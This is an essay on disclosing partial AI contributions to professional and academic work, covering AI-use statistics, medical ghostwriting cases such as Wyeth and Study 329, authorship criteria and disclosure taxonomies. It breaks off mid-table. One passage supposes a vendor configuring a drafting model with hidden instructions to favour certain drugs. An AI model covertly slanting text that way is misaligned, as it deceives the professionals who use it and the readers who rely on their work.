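# Disclosing partial AI contributions to professional work

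## How AI enters professional work and what disclosure is for

Professionals in research, law, medicine, engineering and many other fields now use AI models for parts of the work they sign. A model may fix the grammar of a report, translate it, write its first draft, suggest its main idea or find a flaw in its argument. A *partial AI contribution* is any part an AI system played in a work that a person presents as their own, short of producing all of it. *AI disclosure* is what the person tells editors, clients, courts or readers about the AI's contribution.

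People have not settled which AI contributions must be disclosed, to whom, or in what detail. According to Weaver, Seghers and colleagues, even academic publishing, where the debate is furthest along, has no shared standard. They are running a global consultation under the World Conference on Research Integrity to write one for research articles.

### How common AI use is

In August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily, according to Gallup's ongoing survey, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Daily use was 24% in professional services, 29% in finance and 44% in technology. These figures are self-reported and don't show what employees use AI for.

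Researchers can also estimate AI use in published papers from the text itself, because AI models use certain words unusually often. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) examined about 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers from 2017 to 2025 and tracked 379 marker words whose use jumped after ChatGPT appeared. Some are common, such as "these" and "potential", and many are less so, such as "exacerbating" and "invaluable".

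Their reasoning goes as follows. Let q be the share of papers that contain a given marker word, h the share that would contain it if nobody used AI, a the share among AI-assisted papers, and β the share of papers that had AI help. Then

q = (1 − β)h + βa.

The researchers could measure q, and they estimated h by extending the trend of 2018–2022. They could not observe a, but it cannot exceed 1, and so

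β ≥ (q − h) / (1 − h).

In December 2025, half of abstracts contained the word "these", while the old trend predicted a third. Dividing the excess (0.17) by the share of abstracts expected to lack the word (0.67) implies that at least 25% were written with AI help. Counting a single word identifies only some of the assisted papers, so Holzwarth and colleagues counted papers containing any word from a larger set, chosen to give the highest lower bound with an acceptable margin of error. For full papers in December 2025, that bound was 89%.

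The weak point in the estimate is h. Scientists who read a lot of AI-written text may pick up its vocabulary, which would inflate the estimate, while others now avoid the telltale words, which would lower it. Holzwarth and colleagues think both effects are small compared with that of direct AI editing. A separate analysis of astronomy, *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026), found AI assistance at a similar level, in 87% of papers from the first half of 2026, up from 54% in 2025 and 20% in 2024.

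### Why "did you use AI?" is too coarse a question

Readers learn very little from a "yes" on AI use if it would apply to nine in ten papers. The 89% can include papers with a single AI-edited paragraph as well as papers that a model drafted from start to finish.

It also matters which part of a paper AI helped with. Holzwarth and colleagues compared passages of equal length from December 2025 and estimated AI help in 68% of those from Discussion sections, where authors interpret their findings, and 32% of those from Methods sections. Their estimate for all of 2025 also differed by language, at 37% for countries where most people speak English natively and 72% for the rest. This suggests that a good deal of the use is help with English, though word counts cannot distinguish a sentence AI polished from one it generated.

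Word counts also cannot detect ideas that came from AI. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. The scientists often asked the model what to investigate, and they also asked it to refine or evaluate their own questions. According to the Chinese news report 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), about 68% of the scientists had sent at least three messages exploring or improving research ideas. In about 23% of such messages, the scientist asked the model to propose a research question, in 36% to improve an existing idea, and in 35% to help with a specific question the scientist supplied. The study came from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its subjects had signed up to use the product, so the 68% figure cannot be generalized to all scientists. The study does show that people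 use AI to develop ideas before they write, and the final text may contain none of the AI's words.

A missing disclosure is even harder to interpret than a statement that AI was used. *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026) lists four things it can currently mean: the authors used no AI, used it in ways they considered minor, used it in important ways and chose not to say so, or never thought about disclosure. The last two are common, and readers can't tell them from the others.

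Seghers, Weaver and Perkins (2026), in *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure in Research*, presented at a conference in May 2026, describe two disclosures that would look the same on a form with a single checkbox for AI use. In one, a research team reported that software had transcribed its interviews and sorted the participants' job titles into four categories, and that AI had no part in the analysis or the writing. In the other, a sole author explained that ChatGPT had written the first draft of the article from the slides of a workshop.

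### Six test cases

The six cases below cover the main ways AI enters a piece of work. In each, a person reads the result, accepts it and signs it.

1. AI corrects grammar. It fixes agreement, spelling and punctuation, and the author's sentences otherwise stand.
2. AI rewrites paragraphs for clarity. The points are the author's, while much of the wording and some of the emphasis come from the model.
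3. AI translates the author's text. Every word in the new language comes from the model, and every claim from the author.
4. AI writes a first draft from the author's notes. The author then corrects and reworks it.
5. AI proposes the central idea, and the human writes every word.
6. AI criticises the argument, and the author changes the conclusion.

These cases are all plausible. The workshop author's article is case 4, and the account of it is unusually detailed. The author corrected the model's summary of the main idea, edited the draft heavily, and later went back to ChatGPT for better axis labels for a figure. Another team in the Seghers and colleagues collection came close to cases 5 and 6 in a single paper. It used ChatGPT to generate ideas and initial text for one section, which people then rewrote. It also had the model check the whole manuscript for errors and omissions, which it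 called a "synthetic peer review", and used the criticism in its final revision.

Much of the disagreement about disclosure is over where the *disclosure threshold*, the point at which an AI contribution must be disclosed, falls among these cases. Many proposals tie it to *substantive use*, meaning AI use that shapes or replaces human judgement, or that changes meaning, results or interpretation. Case 1 normally falls below that threshold. Whether Case 2 does depends on the field. Seghers and colleagues asked their audience whether a chemical engineer should disclose AI language-polishing, and then asked the same about a philosopher. Rephrasing usually leaves an engineer's result unchanged, but it can change a philosopher's argument.

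### Authorship, acknowledgement, contributorship and disclosure

Research publishing already has several ways to record who did what, and AI disclosure is easy to confuse with them.

*Authorship* is public credit for a work joined to responsibility for it. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, has the best-known definition. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author is someone who meets all four of these criteria:

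- they contributed substantially to conceiving or designing the work, or to gathering, analysing or interpreting its data;
- they drafted the work or critically reviewed its intellectual content;
- they approved the version for publication;
- they agreed to answer for the whole work, and to see that any question about its accuracy or integrity gets a proper investigation.

*Acknowledgement* is for people who helped but don't meet all four authorship criteria. ICMJE's examples of such help include raising money, general supervision, writing assistance, language editing and proofreading. Readers may assume that the people acknowledged endorse the findings, so ICMJE advises editors to require their written permission.

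*Contributorship* is a statement of what each person did, such as designing the study, collecting the data, or writing the text. An author list alone doesn't show this. Contributorship doesn't settle how much work qualifies someone as an author, so ICMJE keeps its authorship criteria even for journals that publish detailed contributions.

Like a declaration of funding, AI disclosure tells the reader how the work came about, without giving credit or assigning responsibility. ICMJE rules out AI as an author because AI cannot be responsible for the work, but it tells authors to report AI writing help in the acknowledgements and AI data analysis in the methods. The acknowledgements section is a slightly misleading place for the note, because a chatbot cannot give permission to be named or endorse a finding, and the note is meant to inform the reader rather than to thank the chatbot.

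Imagining a person in the model's place lets us apply the ICMJE authorship criteria. An assistant who only turned an author's notes into a first draft, as in case 4, gave writing assistance and would get an acknowledgement. A colleague who supplied the central idea, as in case 5, made a substantial contribution to the conception of the work. ICMJE holds that everyone who meets this first criterion should have the chance to take part in drafting, review and final approval, so the colleague would have a claim to be offered authorship before writing anything. Case 6 is less clear, because commenting on a draft ordinarily merits an acknowledgement, but a critic who changed how the authors interpreted their data starts to look like a co-author. By this standard, the amount of someone's text in a document is a poor measure of their contribution.

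### What disclosure is for

People who agree that authors should disclose AI use often want it for different reasons. Weaver and colleagues report that respondents in the first round of the global consultation debated whether disclosure should mainly serve accountability, reproducibility, ethical transparency or all of these. Most of what people want from disclosure falls under four practical purposes.

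One purpose of disclosure is fair credit. The World Conference on Research Integrity's *Towards a reporting standard for AI disclosure* (2025) starts from the old expectation that researchers acknowledge work that is not their own. Acknowledging a human helper protects that person. An AI system has no career to protect, so the concern with AI is that the person who signs the work may receive too much credit from an employer, a prize committee or a client who is paying for that person's skill.

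Disclosure also lets readers judge reliability if it tells them what the AI did and what kind of mistake it could have introduced. In a good example from the Seghers and colleagues collection, a team disclosed that it had used AI to help find themes in project reports and that authors who knew the projects had checked the output. They found no invented material, but the AI had assigned some themes wrongly, so readers know which part of the analysis to treat with care.

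Editors and clients cannot apply their rules to AI use they do not know about. Some of these rules apply regardless of the quality of the work. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* warns reviewers and editors against uploading a submitted manuscript to an AI system that cannot assure confidentiality, unless the authors give explicit permission. To enforce this rule, a journal needs to know which system a reviewer used and what they entered into it.

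The remaining purpose of disclosure is to trace errors. The World Conference on Research Integrity document points out that if someone discovers a bias or fault in a particular model, good disclosures let readers work out which published results it may have affected. They also give integrity committees a starting point for investigating complaints. The label "AI-assisted" is useless for this because an investigator needs the tool's name, the task it performed and, preferably, its version.

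These purposes can diverge within a single piece of work. In case 3, suppose a structural engineer writes an inspection report in Portuguese and has an AI system translate it into English for a client. The engineer reads English well enough to follow the translation, but not well enough to notice if a nuance is lost.

When an engineer uses AI to translate a report from Portuguese into English, fair credit requires almost no disclosure, because the measurements, analysis and conclusions are all the engineer's. But if the original says that a crack *may* widen and the English says that it *will*, the client could close a building for no reason. The client therefore needs to know that the English text is a machine translation, whether anyone fluent in both languages compared the two versions, and which one counts if they differ. If the contract forbids sending the client's documents to outside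 services, the client also needs the name of the translation service before the engineer uploads anything, so a note at the end of the report would come too late. If a dispute breaks out two years later, the investigator will want a record of the tool, its version, the date and the Portuguese original, though few readers of the report would ever open it.

In case 5, disclosure matters more for assigning credit than for judging whether the work is sound. Suppose an AI system proposes a theorem and a mathematician proves it and writes the paper. A reader who checks the proof learns nothing about its soundness from knowing where the theorem came from, but a committee deciding whether to give the mathematician a prize for thinking of the theorem would want to know.

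## What medical ghostwriting showed about hidden contributors

Medical journals had to deal with hidden writers long before AI models could write usable text. A *ghostwriter* writes a substantial part of a work but is not named on it. A *guest author* is named despite having done too little to deserve it. In medicine the two often occurred together, when a drug company hired a firm to write an article and a professor who had done little of the work signed it. An AI model that drafts a report for a professional to sign seems to take the hired writer's place. The comparison is only partly right, and the medical cases help show where it fails.

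### Wyeth and DesignWrite

The best-documented case concerns Prempro, a hormone treatment for menopause that the drug company Wyeth sold from the mid-1990s. More than 14,000 plaintiffs sued over breast cancer they developed while taking it. During the litigation, *PLoS Medicine* and *The New York Times* persuaded the court to unseal about 1,500 documents. In *The Haunting of Medical Journals*, Fugh-Berman (2010) used them to reconstruct how Wyeth worked with DesignWrite, a medical communications company. She had been a paid expert witness for the plaintiffs but was not paid for the article, and much of her evidence is in the companies' own words.

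The drafting followed a fixed order. DesignWrite wrote a first draft, sent it to Wyeth, and worked Wyeth's comments into a second. This company-approved draft went to the academic whose name would appear on the article. Any comments from the academic went into a third draft, which DesignWrite helped to submit. DesignWrite also answered the journals' peer reviewers. The documents use "writer" for the ghostwriter and "author" for the person who signed.

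Wyeth paid DesignWrite $25,000 for each of four reports on trials of low-dose Prempro, and $20,000 (later $25,000) for a review article. DesignWrite charged $10,000 to edit a manuscript that someone else had written. Fugh-Berman found no evidence that anyone paid the academics to be listed as authors. Between 1997 and 2003, the arrangement produced more than 50 peer-reviewed publications on Wyeth's hormone products.

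Wyeth and DesignWrite planned the messages of these articles in advance. At a meeting in 2000, they discussed John Eden as the author of an article questioning whether progestins, one of the two hormones in Prempro, cause breast cancer. On the assignment form, the ghostwriter was asked to explain "why progestins may not be responsible for the incidence of breast cancer" in women on the treatment. The article was published under Eden's name in 2003 and described the epidemiological evidence as inconsistent. A year earlier, the Women's Health Initiative, a large randomised trial, had found that hormone therapy raised the risk of breast cancer. Despite these records, people disagreed about whether the article was ghostwritten. A US appeals court wrote in 2009 that the "true author" was the writing company, but the journal's publisher investigated and told Eden in 2010 that it did not believe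 the article was ghostwritten.

The academics had some power over the text. Karen Mittleman, who supervised DesignWrite's writers, told a prospective co-author, Sandra Leiblum, that "we become your postdocs" and that she would have "complete editorial control". Leiblum asked whether this made her more of an editor than the main writer. She then objected to many factual errors in the material and to its emphasis on hormones over relationships in explaining sexuality after menopause. She agreed to be an author only after DesignWrite had made the many changes she wanted.

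Other authors had control only over changes that didn't interfere with the marketing. When one wanted to shorten a paper on bone loss and aim it at practitioners, those at a planning meeting agreed, provided that the paper still presented hormone therapy as the most cost-effective prevention. Another tried to credit the ghostwriter as a co-author and failed.

Fugh-Berman concludes that ghostwritten articles almost certainly contributed to the use of hormones by millions of women who had no medical need for them. Winker, a *PLoS Medicine* editor, acknowledges in a later reflection, *Outing Wyeth and Their Hired Ghosts*, that it is not possible to quantify that harm from the documents.

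### Study 329

In Study 329, SmithKline Beecham (now part of GlaxoSmithKline) tested the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) in teenagers with major depression. A 2001 article with 22 named authors reported that the drug was safe and effective. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a writer at a hired firm produced all the drafts with limited input from the named authors, and the article thanked her only for "editorial assistance". The named authors deny that the article was ghostwritten. Critics also allege that at least 10 of the 22 made no substantial contribution, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025).

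Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) reanalysed the trial's data in *Restoring Study 329*. The 275 participants had taken paroxetine, the older antidepressant imipramine, or a placebo for eight weeks. Scores on a standard depression scale fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo, differences small enough to be due to chance. Suicidal thoughts and behaviour were more common on paroxetine, which the original coding had partly hidden. According to *Sharing Individual Participant Data within the Context of the Trial Reporting System*, the reanalysts read the original case forms for 34% of participants and found events under mild labels such as "mood lability" that they judged to be suicidality. Two of the reanalysts had worked for plaintiffs or their lawyers in paroxetine cases, but they published their data tables and code for others to check.

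Study 329 is better evidence about misreporting than about ghostwriting, because a sponsor can miscode side effects whoever writes the prose. It does show that a long list of authors may do little for accountability. The journal attached no warning to the article until September 2025, when it published an expression of concern shortly after a critic sued. Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026) reported that a judge dismissed the suit in March 2026 because the critic had not shown that a journal article is a consumer product under the law he relied on, and that the journal's own review was still open at the time.

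### How common hidden contributors were

Litigation exposes the worst cases, so it cannot show how common ghostwriting was. In *Ghost Authorship in Industry-Initiated Randomised Trials*, Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2007) compared the protocols and published articles for all 44 published industry-initiated trials that the ethics committees for Copenhagen and Frederiksberg had approved in 1994–1995. They counted people as ghost authors if they had written the protocol, analysed the statistics or written the manuscript but were not named in the article, even in the acknowledgements. They found ghost authors in 33 trials (75%, 95% confidence interval 60% to 87%). The figure rose to 91% when they included people who had earned authorship but were only thanked in the article.

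In 31 of the trials, the ghost authors were statisticians. The researchers had little way to detect unnamed writers, so the 75% figure mostly measures undisclosed analysis rather than writing. In an accompanying commentary, *Authors, Ghosts, Damned Lies, and Statisticians*, Wager (2007) also points out that the researchers' definition of ghost authorship follows ICMJE's authorship criteria only loosely.

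Surveys give much lower numbers. *Honorary and ghost authorship in high impact biomedical journals* (Wislar, Flanagin and colleagues, 2011) reports a survey that asked corresponding authors who had done what on 896 articles from 2008 in six leading medical journals. The survey found a guest author, a ghost author or both in 21% of articles. Ghost authorship had fallen from 11.5% in 1996 to 7.9%, while guest authorship had barely moved, from 19.3% to 17.6%. The news service HealthDay reported a significant decrease, but a *BMJ* editorial, *Honorary and ghost authorship* (Baskin and Gross, 2011), held that the problem had not substantially declined. Both descriptions are defensible, since only ghost authorship had clearly dropped.

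The gap between 8% and 75% probably has two causes. The survey by Wislar and colleagues covered research, reviews and editorials by all kinds of authors, while the Danish sample contained only company trials. The survey also relied on people to report breaches in their own articles.

Undeserved credit is common even where no company is paying. *And the credit goes to …*, a survey of social scientists, found ghost authors on about 3% of some 1,900 papers, but about 43% had at least one guest author by ICMJE's criteria. It identified 134 named authors who had contributed nothing. Meursinge Reynders, ter Riet and colleagues (2024) pooled many surveys and reached the conclusion stated in their title, *Honorary authorship is highly prevalent in health sciences*.

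### Naming the writer

Journals asked authors to name professional writers and say who paid them, but did not ban the practice. *PLoS Medicine*, for example, requires authors to declare the involvement of any professional medical writer. *Legal Remedies for Medical Ghostwriting* describes a harmless version of the practice, in which a research group controls its own data and analysis and hires someone to write them up. Bias is less of a concern in that case, and an explicit account of the writer's role is enough.

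It is hard to say how well the rule has worked. Bernisson (2026), in *A portrait of commissioned literature*, assembled 29,911 papers that involved medical writing, but she found most of them by searching for acknowledgements of it, so they cannot show how often authors leave the acknowledgement out. She traced a smaller, more useful group of 4,784 papers through the websites of writing and research companies, or through lists of publications released in litigation. Of these, 868 (18%) acknowledged a writing company and 1,609 (34%) listed one among the authors' affiliations, so at least 48% named a company in neither place.

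That 48% is not a rate of ghostwriting. Some of the companies also run research, so their staff may not have drafted every paper on their websites, and some of the papers may predate the rules. The figure also cannot show whether matters improved. The drop in ghost authorship between 1996 and 2008 suggests that they did, but it is based on self-reports and cannot be attributed to any particular policy.

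Bernisson also argues that naming the writer is not enough when a company has planned a whole series of articles, because "medical writing" describes the smallest part of the company's role. The Wyeth case supports her. In 2002 a medical journal mailed 128,000 physicians a supplement on hormones and breast health that acknowledged an "unrestricted educational grant" from Wyeth. Readers knew that Wyeth had paid, but not that DesignWrite had drafted the articles at $25,000 each or that Wyeth's marketing staff had commented on the text.

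### Three wrongs that can occur separately

People use "ghostwriting" for at least three different wrongs. The first is hiding from readers that someone with a stake in the message shaped the text. The second is gaining a reputation for work someone else did. The third is being named as the author of work one doesn't understand well enough to explain or defend.

Leiblum's article shows that a company's hidden role can matter to readers even when the named author contributed to the paper and can answer for it. She knew the subject, corrected the draft and could presumably have defended the result. The social scientists who signed papers they had not worked on took false credit with no apparent sponsor involved. On authors who cannot answer for their papers, Gøtzsche recalls in *What Should Be Done To Tackle Ghostwriting in the Medical Literature?* single-author drug papers that used statistics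 far beyond the author's abilities and didn't say who had done them.

### Which of them carry over to AI drafting

Concealed interest is a wrong that requires an outside party, such as Wyeth, that gains from a particular message and can get that message into the text. The company that makes a general-purpose model usually has no stake in whether progestins cause cancer, so an ordinary AI draft of a medical review lacks what made the Wyeth articles dangerous. Calling all undisclosed AI drafting "ghostwriting" extends the outrage over those articles to cases that usually lack the reason for it.

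A vendor or a prompt writer can still introduce a concealed interest. A model's maker has a stake when the subject is AI regulation or a rival's product. A firm that supplies a drafting tool to doctors could give the model hidden standing instructions to favour certain drugs. A company in Wyeth's position could use a model instead of DesignWrite, have its marketing staff write the prompt, and send the draft to the professor. If the professor then declared that "AI assisted with drafting", the statement would be accurate, but readers would not learn who had given the instructions. To expose a concealed interest, a disclosure has to identify who configured the tool and who wrote the prompt, at least when that was not the author.

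Models can also slant a text when nobody stands to gain. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research in which automatic suggestions influenced what people wrote even when the suggestions did not match their opinions. This is a reason to check a draft for slant even when there is no sponsor to declare.

Ghostwriting gives named authors false credit. The *PLoS Medicine* editorial *Ghostwriting* (2009) states that readers who see academics' names on a paper assume those academics did the work and wrote it up from their own expertise. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* adds that careers depend on publications, so authors with hidden help gain an unfair advantage over those without it. Both points also apply to help from AI, because the people who lose out are the author's rivals for a job.

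How much hidden help matters depends on what readers still infer from an author's name. Now that AI help is so common, fluent English is no longer much evidence of a scientist's writing skill, and nearly every competitor can get the same help. Credit for polished prose may therefore become less of an issue, but credit for the idea or the analysis will remain one as long as committees base hiring and prizes on them.

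Of the wrongs in medical ghostwriting, having an author who cannot answer for the work carries over most fully to AI, and AI may make it worse. A physician who could not run a complex statistical model can now ask an AI system to run it and write up the findings, and so end up in the position of Gøtzsche's single authors with no company involved. A ghostwritten paper at least had a statistician or writer who knew why it was written as it was. In the Eden case, lawyers could trace one claim from a planning meeting to an assignment form to the printed page. With an AI draft, the nearest equivalent is the prompt and chat history, if anyone kept them. Still, a professional who has checked every claim in an AI draft can answer for it, which someone who wrote every word may be unable to do if they misunderstood their own data.

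### Why final approval does not prove a contribution

People often defend AI drafting by saying that a person read and approved the result. The named authors in the Wyeth case could have said the same. DesignWrite sent them drafts, invited their comments and told at least one of them that she had complete control. Leiblum approved a text after forcing many corrections. Under the same procedure, someone with no comments could have approved a draft unchanged, and readers of the published papers could not have told the two approvals apart.

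A colleague asked Gerald Burr of Wyeth whether the company could reuse papers it had already commissioned. In an e-mail, Burr advised giving the new authors the ghostwriter's draft, from before the original author had modified it, and letting them modify it under their own names. "Wyeth owns Karen's draft, not the final publication," he wrote. Several people could sincerely approve articles that came from the same draft, and only a comparison with that draft would show what each of them had added.

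Approval has some value as evidence when the person could realistically have refused and knew enough to see when they should. Leiblum's refusal changed the article, but the evidence of her contribution is her list of corrections, which her signature alone would not have revealed. The ICMJE reflects this by making final approval one of four conditions for authorship. In the earlier case where AI writes a first draft from the author's notes, the author contributes the notes and the reworking, and a statement that they approved the final version describes neither.

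### The AI ghostwriter effect

Draxler and colleagues tested whether people treat an AI model as they might treat a ghostwriter. In July 2022, before ChatGPT came out, they asked 30 people to post postcards online from an imagined trip to New York. Each person produced four: one they wrote themselves, one written by the language model GPT-3 that they could edit by up to 30 words, one they chose from three AI versions, and one AI version they used unchanged. Participants mostly said that the AI texts belonged to the AI, but only six or seven of the 30 mentioned AI in the blank author field for each type of AI postcard. The researchers called this mismatch the AI ghostwriter effect.

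Some participants defended leaving the AI out by calling it a tool. One thought it fine "as long as the person using the AI reviews the text", which again uses final approval as the defence. Others worried that the recipient would be offended by the lack of effort.

A preregistered replication in December 2022 gave 96 people two AI-written postcards each, one presented as written by an AI and the other by a human ghostwriter called Sasha. This time participants picked authors from a menu that included "AI", "GPT-3" and "Sasha", and 71 of them (74%) credited the AI while 79 (82%) credited the human. The menu is the most likely reason the share crediting the AI rose from about a fifth in the earlier study to about three quarters, though the two studies also differed in other ways.

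The comparison with a human ghostwriter is shakier than the paper suggests. It reports that people credited the AI significantly less often, with a test statistic of 31.92. The test it names, McNemar's, looks only at people who credited one ghostwriter and not the other. If *b* people credited only the human and *c* only the AI, the statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*).

Here *b* − *c* is 79 − 71 = 8, so *b* + *c* is at least 8 and the statistic is at most 64/8 = 8. The published value is inconsistent with the published counts, and the gap may be due to chance.

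These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. Participants were signing postcards, with no employer, editor or client to mislead, and both studies predate the first journal policies on crediting AI. The finding most relevant to professional disclosure is that participants mentioned AI far less often when given a blank author field than when given a menu that listed it.

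## Ways of classifying who or what contributed

If people mention AI more readily when a form lists it, the other items on the form matter too. Research journals have been developing lists of human contributions since the 1990s, and since 2024 several groups have drawn up separate lists for AI.

### From authors to contributors

The lists of human contributions go back to a proposal to replace authors with "contributors". *When Authorship Fails* (Rennie, Yank and Emanuel, 1997) argued that authorship suits an article with one author but not one with many specialised authors, because readers cannot tell who did what. This makes it unclear who deserves credit, and even less clear who is responsible. The paper proposed that journals name everyone who took part as a contributor and publish what each person did, so that journals would no longer separate authors from the people they merely thank.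 Some contributors would also be guarantors, who vouch for the whole work.

Smith (1997), the editor of the *BMJ*, responded that September in *Authorship is dying* by offering to print lists of contributors and guarantors with original research whenever the authors wanted them. Someone who only suggested the idea for a study could appear on such a list but would fail ICMJE's current test for authorship. Smith was less sure about guarantors. Rennie, Yank and Emanuel expected them to "organise, oversee, and double check" the project, but Smith doubted that anyone could double-check a study combining molecular biology, statistics and economics. A guarantor might instead resemble a government minister, who answers for a department without doing its work. *The Lancet* adopted contributor lists but not guarantors.

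Someone who signs an AI-assisted article is in much the same position as a guarantor. On the stricter view they must have checked the AI's work, while on Smith's view they could take responsibility for it without checking it.

### CRediT and what it leaves out

Contributor statements varied from journal to journal until 2015, when the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT) offered a standard list of 14 roles. They are conceptualization, methodology, software, validation, formal analysis, investigation, resources, data curation, original drafting, review and editing, visualization, supervision, project administration and funding acquisition. One person can have several roles, and several people can share one. *CRediT role descriptors*, the official definitions from the US standards body NISO, state that the roles are not meant to determine who counts as an author.

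*Enhancing, Understanding and Adoption of the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT)* (Hosseini, Kerridge and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.5% of the research articles, preprints and conference papers with searchable full text in a large database used CRediT in 2024. Many journals collect the roles only as a note at the end of the manuscript, so databases cannot easily add them up.

CRediT gives little information about how much each contributor did. A journal can mark each contribution as lead, equal or supporting, but this is optional, as the metadata organisation Dublin Core notes. CRediT also doesn't measure quality, so a good hypothesis and a bad one both count as conceptualization.

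The validation role partly covers checking. It includes verifying results and other outputs, and Hosseini and colleagues list fact-checking and benchmarking among their examples. A reader can learn that someone did validation, but not which results they checked, how they checked them, or whose work it was.

The writing roles are also very broad. If a person had done the AI's part in the six test cases, proposing the central idea would count as conceptualization. Writing the first draft would count as original drafting, and so would translating the text, because NISO includes "substantive translation" in that role. The other three cases would all count as review and editing, so someone who fixed the commas would get the same role as someone whose criticism overturned the conclusion.

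CRediT would not have exposed what was wrong with the Wyeth articles either. *The ICMJE Recommendations and pharmaceutical marketing* points out that CRediT has no roles for instigating a paper, owning its data or marketing a product. *How Industry Uses the ICMJE Guidelines to Manipulate Authorship* recommends giving a paper's origin as much emphasis as its authors and contributors, because origination is a process that no individual's role captures.

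### Why an AI system does not fit

Rennie, Yank and Emanuel wanted journals to publish what each person contributed, so that contributors could accept credit and responsibility for their part. An AI model can write a draft, but it cannot accept credit or responsibility for it.

This leaves a journal with two poor ways to fit AI into CRediT. If it lists the model under original drafting, nobody is responsible for the draft, and CRediT has no guarantor role to make someone responsible. If it lists the person who prompted the model, someone is responsible, but readers will think that person wrote the draft.

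CRediT already tends to credit the person who uses an AI model. Hosseini and colleagues give applying AI models to predict outcomes as an example of formal analysis, and the role goes to whoever applied them. That makes sense when a researcher chooses a model as a tool, as they might choose a regression, but less so when the model also selected the analysis.

CRediT is still in its original 2015 version. Hosseini and colleagues mention AI among the changes in research since then, but write that revising it would take resources that are currently unavailable, and that adding too many roles would make the list harder to use.

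### Lists of tasks for AI

The schemes made for AI separate credit from responsibility. They leave all the responsibility with people and record what the AI did, not just whether it was used. This detail suits what people care about. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) found that readers and writers judged the need for disclosure by how AI had contributed, not just by whether it had.

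Kari Weaver, a librarian at the University of Waterloo, adapted CRediT for this purpose. Under Weaver's scheme, set out in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure (AID) Framework*, authors end their paper with a statement made up of headings, each followed by a short description in their own words. One of the 14 possible headings is for the tool, its version and the dates of use, and the others include conceptualization, data analysis, interpretation, translation, and privacy and security. A sample entry under review and editing, "sentence-level revisions and metaphor options", is much more informative than a ticked box would be.

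AID has no heading for an AI-written first draft. Weaver removed overlaps with CRediT to reflect the rule that AI cannot be an author, and CRediT's original drafting role has no counterpart in AID. But AI can still write a first draft, and an author who used one would have to list it under review and editing, where readers would take it for a smaller contribution.

*GAIDeT (Generative AI Delegation Taxonomy)*, by Suchikova, Tsybuliak and colleagues (2025), divides research into broad stages and then into specific tasks, such as translation or writing code. The taxonomy came out of a dispute over papers that listed ChatGPT as an author. An online form, the *GAIDeT Declaration Generator*, has fields for who delegated the tasks and which model they used, a checklist of tasks in eight groups, and an optional comment box. It then produces a statement to paste into the paper. Naming the person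 who delegated the work is an improvement on AID because it gives an editor someone to ask.

In *Taxonomy of Delegation* (Pinter and Suchikova, 2025), an interview, Suchikova explains why GAIDeT records tasks rather than prompts. Tools change quickly, but an editor will always understand a task such as "translation". A project may also involve hundreds of prompts, which can contain confidential data, and even a complete log would not reproduce the output without the same model version and settings. These are good reasons not to publish every prompt but weaker reasons not to keep them, because an investigator who wants to know whether the model or the author proposed a hypothesis can read the conversation without rerunning it.

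STM, an association of academic publishers, took a narrower approach. STM's *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025) lists nine activities:

- improving the language or formatting of the manuscript;
- writing or drafting its content;
- translating it for publication;
- making illustrative images;
- tidying the presentation of data;
- visualising data or results;
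- tidying the presentation of code;
- finding references;
- presenting AI-made content as though it were original research data.

The list covers only the preparation of the manuscript, so an AI system could propose the hypothesis, design the study and analyse the results without doing any of the nine activities. The last item is also odd in a list meant for declarations, because it describes fabricating data, which people are unlikely to declare.

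The broadest list comes from the global consultation on AI disclosure, for which Weaver and colleagues proposed 18 research tasks in July 2026. These include idea generation, hypothesis development, literature search, study design, data collection, analysis, drafting, translation and editing. They left out funding applications and project management, which AID and CRediT include in whole or part, because AI help with these is unlikely to affect what an article reports. Weaver and colleagues include people who worked on AID, GAIDeT and the STM list, so their proposal comes closest to merging the three. It may still change, since the organisers plan to refine a draft "Vancouver Standard" between late 2026 and early 2027, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* (2026).

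### What the task lists miss

The most surprising gap in the 18 tasks is criticism of arguments, since "auditing" covers only computer code and data. A researcher who changed a conclusion because a model found a flaw in the reasoning would have to report the model's help as editing or leave it out. Interpreting results also has no task of its own, although AID has a heading for it.

A task label also covers very different amounts of help. STM's drafting activity applies when AI wrote "part or all" of the manuscript. Under GAIDeT, ticking data analysis could mean a model suggested one statistical test or ran the whole analysis. Authors can explain in GAIDeT's comment box, but a database that stores only the ticked tasks will lose the explanation.

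None of the four lists has a category for what people checked. GAIDeT looks most like it has one, because its standard declaration states that the author delegated the tasks "under full human oversight". But the form has no question about oversight, so the template supplies that phrase even if the author checked nothing. Suchikova and colleagues specify how much oversight the delegated tasks require, but this doesn't show that anyone provided it. In *GAIDeT*, a Leiden Madtrics blog post, the scheme's developers concede that the scheme "cannot guarantee verification".

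That post criticises disclosures such as "We used ChatGPT to improve clarity" for being vague, but its own disclosure also lacks detail. The developers say at the end that they used ChatGPT-4 for translation, proofreading and editing. Naming the tasks helps, but they don't say who delegated them or whether the model translated the whole post or a few phrases.

Weaver and colleagues treat human checking as a separate question, which they put to researchers in the second round of their consultation. This design seems right to me only if the answer appears next to the task it concerns.

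### Facets

Another approach describes the same piece of text along several scales at once. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (Xexéo, 2026) defines six such scales, or facets. Form, generation and evaluation make up a core version, and the other three are for cases that need more detail.

| Facet | What it describes | Levels |
|---|---|---|
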